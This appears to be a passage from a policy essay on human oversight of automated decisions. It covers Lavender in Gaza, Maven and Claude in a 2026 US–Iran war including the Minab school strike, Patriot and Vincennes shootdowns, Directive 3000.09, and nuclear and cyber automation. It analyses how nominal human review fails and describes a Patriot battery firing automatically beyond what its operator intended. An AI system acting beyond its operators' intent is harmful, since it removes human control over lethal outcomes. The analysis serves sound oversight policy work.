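Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen, made the best-known argument against rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the experimental evidence does not support the rules' assumption that people can oversee an algorithm effectively. The rules still let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm on the ground that a person will catch its mistakes, and then blame that person for any that get through. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green concludes that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

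Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds per refusal, fit this description well. Simply banning unreviewed refusals would not have helped, because the doctors had formally reviewed every one.

A defender of oversight rules could point out that people with authority and time sometimes change results. In Dane County, officers' freedom to disagree protected people from a score that recommended bail too often. In Medicare's WISeR programme, reviewers in Texas approved more than half of the requests that had not passed at first. Green could reply that Dane County's officers decided equally well without the score, so the county would have lost nothing by never adopting it. That reply is convincing for a weak tool, but much less so for one that saves applicants weeks of waiting.

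Another defence of human review is that it is meant to give people a hearing or make someone answerable, so accuracy is the wrong test. This is a serious argument for real review but not for nominal review, because an official who spends 36 seconds on a case does not hear from the person affected and cannot explain the result.

One argument for imperfect human review is that agencies will automate anyway, and some check is better than none. Whether this is true depends on what the legislature would have done without the review. If it would have allowed full automation, even reviewers who catch few of the machine's errors may prevent some harm, provided they overturn few correct decisions. But the promise of review has made things worse if it led the legislature to approve a system it would otherwise have refused.

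Green proposes that agencies, instead of simply removing the reviewers, should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and then show evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The experiments support this demand, because their results differ so much between cadets and civilians, good and bad judges, and strong and weak software that drafters cannot rely on a general figure for how many errors reviewers catch. Dane County shows that a public body can collect such evidence, although it took two and a half years of hearings and another two years of follow-up to learn that the score had made no difference.

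## Reviewing target lists in war

Researchers could test Dane County's risk score because someone recorded what happened after every hearing. Armed forces usually learn much less about their own decisions, and an officer who approves a strike may never find out whether the person killed was a fighter. The rules for autonomous weapons do not apply when software proposes a target and an officer approves it, so in those cases most limits on military AI still rely on the officer's approval. The Israeli army reportedly used a system called Lavender this way in Gaza, and the United States used one called Maven this way in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning of that war, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

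### From intelligence to a strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the stages of targeting in US doctrine. A commander first states what the attacks should achieve. Staff then develop targets, which includes confirming that each is a lawful military objective. They match targets with weapons, the commander decides, units carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the damage. Military lawyers advise at each level of command.

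How long a review takes depends on the target. A naval base stays where it is, so analysts can list it years before a war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list that has grown over decades. Reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A missile launcher on a lorry may be gone within minutes. According to Albergotti, military AI so far mostly helps to find such moving or unknown targets.

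| Step | What people do | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence | Direct drones and satellites, intercept calls | Marks vehicles and buildings in images |
| Developing a target | Confirm what the object is, or who the person is | Scores people, summarises documents, proposes and ranks targets |
| Choosing a weapon | Estimate the effect and the harm to civilians | Compares available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel |
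| Approving the strike | Commander decides, with legal advice | Selects and arranges what the commander sees |
| Striking and assessing | Fire, then study the damage | Passes on the order, reads damage reports, proposes new targets |

Approving a target may be the last thing a person does before the weapon fires. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of the software behind Maven can connect everything from the sensor to the weapon once an operator approves the target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

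### How officers reportedly checked Lavender's names

Lavender worked at the second step, developing targets. Yuval Abraham's sources told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the program learned from data on known militants and then looked for the same features in most of Gaza's population. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's score. The army chose the score above which a person became a target, so lowering that threshold made the list longer.

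The error rate of about 10 percent comes from a test that, according to the officers, intelligence staff ran roughly two weeks into the war. They checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the list for general use and reportedly responded to the result by checking individual names less. Many civilian agencies never test their software this carefully, but affiliation is a loose standard because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians.

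The only remaining check was for the officer to spend 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice. The militant groups had no women in their military wings, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake. The officer did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the score. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work.

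The check could catch a wrong name only if it belonged to a woman. It would not detect a man who was listed because he worked in civil defence, shared a militant's name, or had been given a militant's old phone. If 5 of every 100 wrong names belonged to women, the check would catch 5 percent of the errors, however careful the officer was. The sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, so a wrong name could lead to the deaths of a whole household.

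The army denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may not follow a directive. Logs of which files the officers opened and for how long would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage that it had too few analysts to watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the present system as a single map that combines many data sources. Central Command's version used 179 of them in 2024. A user can select an object the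 software has marked, compare the weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result. Anthropic's Claude has provided the language-model functions, such as summarising documents and answering questions.

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

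The reported rate of recommendations is less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Taken literally, this would mean that Claude suggested a target about every 86 seconds and that almost every suggestion led to a strike. More likely, reporters have used "suggested" and "struck" loosely. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

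The rate of one target every 86 seconds does not show how long each target was reviewed, because many officers work in parallel and some of the targets had been on lists for years. The important figure is how many hours analysts spent confirming that the old entries were still correct, which the Pentagon has not published. At an assumed two hours per target, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which a large command could manage during weeks of preparation but hardly in a day.

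Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. The Pentagon also had fewer people to question these additions. In 2025 it moved to close the office and the specialist centre it had created under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

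CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can validate the software's labels on the same screen. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The comparison shows how much work the software saves, but not whether 20 people notice as many mistakes as 2,000. Being able to validate labels on the screen also doesn't mean that anyone has time to do it.

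### How the school stayed on the target list

The building in Minab had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By 2016, a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own public entrances. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used satellite images to date some of the later changes. The United States did not keep its records of the site up to date.

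| Date | At the site | In US records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | The building counts as military |
| By 2016 | A fence, three public entrances, no watchtowers | No change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | No change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
| 2022 | New walls separate a clinic from its neighbours | No change |
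| February 2026 | Between 170 and 264 pupils are in school | Officers set coordinates from the old entry |

The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, that tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

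A further step called target vetting might have exposed the error. It checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting process.

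Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed warnings that data on potential Iranian targets were severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. The sources are anonymous, and Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's questions.

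The missiles struck during lessons on a Saturday morning. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first one and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room.

### The dispute over AI's part in the strike

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, also blame the people who compiled and checked the list. They describe the base as a fixed target selected long in advance, not the kind AI is mainly used to find. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

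Critics are more concerned about the pace. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence and confirm that a target is military. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality". O'Connor also writes that press reports citing US officials have named over-reliance on AI as a cause, along with old intelligence and ignored warnings.

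The old entry is enough to explain why the school was on the list, and no published evidence shows that Maven or Claude put it there. Albergotti goes too far, however, in suggesting that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. Software that compares new satellite images with old ones might have caught it, but software that reads only the target database would repeat it. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in the old classification and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence", though whether this happened is unknown.

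The critics' and officials' explanations could both be true. A person can fail to update a database, and a fast campaign can then leave too little time for anyone else to notice the error. To separate the two causes, investigators would need to know when the school entered the strike plan, who looked at it in the final days, and what Maven showed them.

### The unpublished inquiry and the death tolls

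In March a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible for the school strike in Iran. The Pentagon then gave the case to a general from outside Central Command, who, according to lawmakers, submitted a report in April. Central Command kept the report. A US official told CNN that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. By 13 July lawmakers were demanding that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump said that month that he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

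Outlook India reported in September that the investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The public therefore knows about the investigators' conclusions only from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously. The phrase "AI-assisted targeting" could mean anything from a wrong recommendation to a map on a screen.

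The death tolls also differ. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. Cohen cites Iranian state media, which reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, 182 in all. Just Security reports at least 165 dead among pupils, teachers and parents. Some reports give only the number of children, which explains part of the variation but not the gap between 120 and 168 children.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, put the total number of dead in March at 168 or more, citing UN and Iranian officials. That gap may exist because someone later mistook this total for the number of children. The authorities may also have revised their count as they identified bodies. All the totals exceed 150, and in every account most of the dead were children.

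### Reviewers who share the system's data

The Minab strike shows that human reviewers cannot find an error in a system's data if they see only that data, even when they are free of haste and automation bias. The database entry for the school classified the building as part of a naval base. A sceptical officer who spent a whole day reviewing the school with only that entry would have found a valid record, matching coordinates and a lawful kind of target, and would have approved it.

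Adding reviewers does not help either if they all rely on the same evidence. If five people each catch half of all errors and work from different evidence, an error has only about a 3 percent chance of getting past all of them. But if all five consult the same entry, they will all miss a mistake in it, and a target can be approved several times without anyone checking the fact it depends on. Just Security says the military lawyers would not have found the error if their review relied on the old classification.

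Reviewers needed evidence from outside the database to find the error. A current satellite image would have shown the playground, and a web search would have turned up the school, which had had an online presence for years. Reuters also found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. The analyst's 2019 note was the independent evidence that the later reviewers lacked.

The alerts about old data did give commanders a reason for doubt, but an alert about an entry's age doesn't show what has changed at the site. It is useful only if the reviewer then checks another source, or removes the target from the list until someone has. The commanders reportedly did neither.

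It is unclear whether a system like Maven makes this problem better or worse. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, praises it for replacing eight or nine separate systems with one. If someone had connected the 2019 note to Maven, commanders might have seen the warning. But when everyone works from the same information, fewer people come across evidence that contradicts it, and a mistake reaches everyone at once.

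In Gaza, by contrast, the raw intelligence on Lavender's targets might have shown, for instance, that a phone had changed hands, but nobody required the reviewing officers to look at it. A rule that reviewers must see the underlying evidence would have improved those checks. In Minab the underlying evidence was wrong, so the rule would have saved the school only if it also required evidence from a second source.

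### What the law of war requires before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires the people who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that they are not attacking civilians or civilian objects. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but this duty of precaution is widely regarded as customary law, which binds all states.

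The article does not mention software, fix a minimum review time or set an acceptable error rate. An officer may use AI to verify a target, but the duty to verify belongs to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the officer cannot meet it by trusting an output that nobody has verified. The protocol requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a school is not in military use.

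Most disputes are about what was feasible. A soldier under fire has little time to check a target, and a crew facing an incoming missile has even less. In Minab, the building had stood in the same place for years and the United States chose the date of the attack. Just Security concludes that relying on such old data is hard to reconcile with the standard, since ordinary satellite images showed that the building had become a school. Even if the need for surprise meant the opening attack could not wait for every check, that would not justify keeping an unverified building on the first day's list.

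If someone saw the result of the first strike and had time to stop the second and third missiles, the duty to call off an attack would apply. If the missiles followed a fixed programme without reassessment, investigators would need to ask whether a pause had been feasible.

The officers' account of Lavender is hard to reconcile with Article 57. The army was preparing to bomb people in their homes, knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and had raw intelligence that an officer could have read. A 20-second check of the target's sex falls far short of doing everything feasible to verify the target, as the article requires. If the independent examinations the army describes took place, whether the army complied would depend on how thorough they were.

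Breaking the duty of precaution is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intentionally attacked civilians or a civilian object. A mistake caused by an old database falls well short of that. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because it can rest on negligence. It also considers commanders unlikely to be liable for a subordinate's crime unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The alerts that CNN's sources describe come closer to such a warning, but they were about the age of the data rather than the school.

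### Whether faster targeting can spare civilians

Commanders want speed mainly for military reasons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". There is also a humanitarian argument for these tools. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts could use the time saved to check targets more carefully.

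AI could also do some of the checking. Targeting experts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times hope that software will compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person. Such a program could check thousands of old entries overnight, which no staff of analysts could do. People have made errors like the one in Minab without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map.

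This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the military does with the time it saves. Feldstein says that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many targets as possible. If a military strikes ten times as many targets a day and halves its error rate, it still hits five times as many wrong targets a day. A defender could reply that the total number of targets is limited, so a faster campaign only finishes the list sooner. Cooper did report in July that the list for Iran was mostly exhausted. If the list is limited, a lower error rate would reduce the total number of mistakes, provided that commanders did not add weaker targets.

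There is little direct evidence for either side. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and the Intercept, examined early American use of the technology in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The rise does not prove that AI was the cause, since the number and type of strikes also affect civilian harm, and early software is a poor guide to the system of 2026. But the finding contradicts the claim that Maven had already made strikes safer.

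Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster. Militaries could ask for tools designed to prevent civilian harm, but Lewis says they rarely do. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

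The US military has a procedure for such checks, in which analysts study all the available intelligence after a notable strike. CNN's sources said the first two stages of this assessment were complete within a week of the strike on Minab, but nobody had ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July. One official said the independent investigation had replaced that stage. The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes on Iran could have used it to avoid another mistake.

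## Decisions that leave seconds or minutes

The commanders who planned the attack on Minab chose its date, so they could have taken longer to check their list, but a crew under missile attack can't extend its review. The crew's review time is the time the missile takes to arrive, minus the time the defence needs to respond. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 27 kilometres away, travelling at 900 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. If the computer needs 5 seconds to establish a track and an interceptor must leave at least 12 seconds before impact, the crew has 13 seconds to decide. The benefits agency could lengthen its reviews by hiring staff, but adding officers to the ship would not give the crew more time, and consulting them would use some of the 13 seconds.

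### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them by how they fly, and its launchers fire interceptors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three men on board. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait on 23 March, carrying Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. In both cases, the system had identified the aircraft as an enemy missile, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

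The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and so threatened the battery's crew. The bomber was descending towards the battery, as such a missile would, and it did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying this type of missile were too broad and that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

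A person gave the order to fire at the Tornado, so a human was in the loop. The second shooting was closer to full automation. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes how the computer tracked a nonexistent ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and the battery fired by itself.

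A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but was "a poor match" for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

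With so few real missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it misclassified one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. The actual rate was much lower, with two aircraft shot down in 41,000 flights, but those two still made up nearly a fifth of the combined total of eleven aircraft and missiles.

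The Defense Science Board found two weaknesses besides the Patriots' excessive autonomy. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and batteries had such weak links to other radars and headquarters that one could be "very much alone". The task force recommended fixing the identification system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control. More control would not have been enough for the crew that shot down the Tornado, because a person already made that decision. The crew lacked a reliable second source to check the computer against.

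### The USS Vincennes and the correct data

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

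The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigators concluded that under stress the crew had fitted the data to the attack they expected.

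Slower or less automated software would not have helped Flight 655, because the software was right and people were already making the decision. In the terms used for the benefits agency, reviewers turned a right output into a wrong decision, whereas with the Tornado they failed to catch a wrong output. A better display might have helped, because the large screens did not show the aircraft's altitude and officers relied on what colleagues called out. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the screens.

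A drafter who looked only at how much the software did would draw opposite corrections from the two cases. But in both cases, a crew had to settle an unfamiliar question in a minute or a few minutes, with no dependable way to check the first answer.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The weapons clause in OpenAI's contract relies on the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says an Army colonel working on counter-drone weapons was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point.

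"Appropriate" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the weapon and the situation, but the directive also sets some firmer conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input from the operator. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The officer who readied the launchers in 2003 apparently missed that distinction.

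Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Department of Defense exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including defences that meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the system and can stop an engagement
- the system attacks materiel, meaning equipment, and does not select people as targets
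- it defends a staffed installation, a crewed vehicle or vessel, or a deployed uncrewed one
- it responds to an attack that is too fast, or involves too many weapons at once, for people to handle each one

Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review, and the department is supposed to document why the exemption applies. The exemption is sensible because a defensive system acts within a small area against something that is already attacking, and people at the site suffer the consequences if it fails.

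However, a Patriot battery guarding an airfield against missiles would probably qualify for the exemption, and this is the kind of weapon that killed three allied airmen. The word "materiel" gives little protection, since it normally includes crewed aircraft. The condition that an operator can stop an engagement also gives less protection than it appears to, because an interceptor may reach its target before the operator has understood the mistake. Fast defences have to be exempt from approval of each shot, but they need not be exempt from senior review before they are fielded, when officials have time to conduct it.

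### Whether the directive changed in 2026

President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, also ordered an updated directive by 3 September and annual reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. No revised text seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is the one to cite for now, though a drafter should check for a newer version before relying on it.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona objected to a hurried update in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He warned of the risk to American troops and their allies, and asked how the department would reduce it if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. The Patriot shootings support his concern, because they harmed people on the weapon's own side. The Pentagon also has reason to hurry, because cheap drones now threaten bases and ships. In November Hegseth issued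 guidance to reform the long approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026).

Analysts also disagree about what the revision should cover. CSIS wants to count the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon, which could bring systems like Maven closer to the directive's stricter review. Today, a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous and avoids that review. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

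Senator Kelly's amendment to the 2027 defence bill would write the 2023 policy into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer expect that this would effectively override Trump's order if the amendment survived. The House committee's version of the bill instead directed the Pentagon to update the directive and, according to the Arms Control Association, left more of the detail to the Pentagon.

### Setting the limits beforehand

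When nobody can review each shot, people can still decide in advance where, when and against what the system may fire. They then supervise it and can switch it off. Engineers describe this as moving the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but more importantly, people make the main decision earlier, when they have time to think.

A captain taking a ship through a strait might allow automatic fire only under these limits:

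- **Place:** the object is within 20 kilometres and heading for the ship.
- **Target:** it is flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second.
- **Time:** permission ends at 06:00, or earlier if the ship's situation changes.
- **Number:** after four interceptors, the system stops and asks.

The system needs a person's approval to fire at anything outside the limits. Under these settings it would not have fired at Flight 655 automatically, because the airliner was thousands of metres up and climbing. The crew could still have shot it down manually, so the captain would also need a rule for objects outside the limits, such as requiring a second officer to read the altitude directly from the data.

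Limits work better if they depend on measurements and locations than on how the computer classifies a target. After the Tornado shooting, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, asked why Patriots were firing at aircraft at all, since the coalition controlled the sky. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that if they could not tell a missile from a plane, they needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. But the Patriots had no assigned air-defence role in that war. They were there to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The computer mistakenly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which made a forbidden target a permitted one. A safe corridor could have protected the Tornado despite that mistake.

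Measurements can be wrong too. White died after the battery tracked a missile that did not exist, so a limit on speed or direction might not have stopped the shot. Keeping the launchers on standby until another source confirmed the missile would have been safer. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic mode. That was feasible because Iraq fired so few missiles. In a heavier attack, the same order might lead to the deaths of people the battery was protecting.

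This arrangement is demanding for the commander, who must foresee what else might enter the area and know which objects the system confuses. The checklist for meaningful human involvement can apply to the decision to switch the system on. The commander needs authority, competence, information and time, and should record the limits and the reasons for them. It is reasonable to expect all of this hours before an attack, but not at 13 seconds' notice.

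The supervisor's job is hard because, after a long quiet watch, a person has to notice quickly that the system is about to do something wrong, and people often miss such rare events. In practice, supervision is best at preventing a mistake from being repeated. The two Patriot shootings were ten days apart, which was ample time to change settings and procedures, even though a single engagement left almost no time to act.

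With this method, nobody judges the particular object, even if an ambulance helicopter happens to meet every condition. An enemy who learned the limits could also fly just outside them. These drawbacks are acceptable when the alternative is to let the missile hit, but a planner could call almost any attack urgent. A launcher about to drive away is also "time-critical". A drafter should therefore reserve the exception for stopping an attack already under way, which is close to what the directive's exemption for defences does.

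### Why nuclear launch is different

A nuclear attack also leaves little time to respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than half that. Once officers have detected the launch and briefed the president, only minutes may remain. Yet several governments have promised to leave decisions to use nuclear weapons to people.

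A mistaken nuclear launch cannot be recalled and could kill millions. The deadline for deciding is also partly a matter of policy. Interceptors are useless after the missile lands, but a country with nuclear submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack. The pressure to decide within minutes comes largely from the wish to fire land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them. A president can choose to wait and confirm the attack, even if that means losing some of those missiles.

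On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

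Much of this story rests on Petrov's own account, and he later put the chance of a real attack at about even. He had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, so saying that he alone prevented a war overstates his role. But his reasoning was sound, and it used information that the satellites did not provide.

A calculation with invented numbers supports him. If a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years and a real attack happens once in a thousand years, there are 100 false alarms for every real attack. Without other evidence, an alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real. A programmer could build such a figure into the software, but nobody knows the true rate of nuclear attacks or has recordings of one to train a model on.

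### The promises and the bills

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. This was the first such joint statement by the United States and China. It was a political commitment with no means of verification. Outside inspectors would struggle to confirm compliance because the relevant software is among both countries' most secret.

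The US defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that "positive human actions" are required to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's stricter draft for 2027 would categorically prohibit AI and autonomous systems in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023.

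Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act contains a similar ban, and her office says the decision should remain solely with the commander in chief. The Senate Armed Services Committee did not mention the nuclear clause when it announced the negotiated defence text, so the announcement does not show whether the ban survived.

| Measure | Legal force | What it keeps for people |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Political commitment | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
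| US–China statement, 2024 | Political commitment | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Human actions that carry out the president's decision |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Draft | The decision to launch or detonate |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Bill | Launch and detonation |
| Gillibrand's bill | Bill | The choice of nuclear targets |

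### Whether a ban matters if AI supplies the warning

Only the 2022 pledge clearly covers the information that reaches the person deciding. Under the other measures, software could combine the satellite and radar data, estimate the size of the attack and rank the possible responses, though the president would still decide. Critics argue that a president who has a few minutes and sees only a screen reporting an attack with 95 percent confidence is hardly freer than the officers who approved Lavender's names. Automation bias would add to the pressure.

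Military leaders answer that using AI to inform a decision is different from letting it make one. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders absorb information faster, but insisted that it must never make the nuclear decision. Better software might filter out the kind of reflections that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm, or detect a real launch sooner, giving the president longer to think. Keeping AI out of warning systems altogether could let through errors that it would have caught.

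The ban on AI launch is still worth having because it rules out a system that fires by itself when it detects an attack, and it preserves the chance for someone to refuse. But it does not guarantee that this person will be well informed. To do that, a rule would also have to cover the warning, by requiring confirmation from a second type of sensor that does not pass through the same software and by giving duty officers access to the original signals. American officers made this kind of check in November 1979, when a training scenario appeared on warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. They contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that the sites had detected nothing.

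### Automated cyber defence

Attacks on computer networks can also happen faster than people can respond. Ransomware encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment. In tests published in 2022, the security company Splunk found that the fastest ransomware encrypted nearly 100,000 files in about six minutes. An analyst who is asleep or working through other alerts will probably be too late to stop it. Many organisations therefore let security software disconnect a suspicious computer immediately and have an analyst review the case afterwards.

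Correcting this decision is usually easy. If the software was wrong, the analyst reconnects the computer and its user has lost an hour's work. If it was right, the organisation could have lost its files while waiting for approval. By contrast, no later review can repair a Patriot crew's mistake. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, so a military drafter needs separate rules for them.

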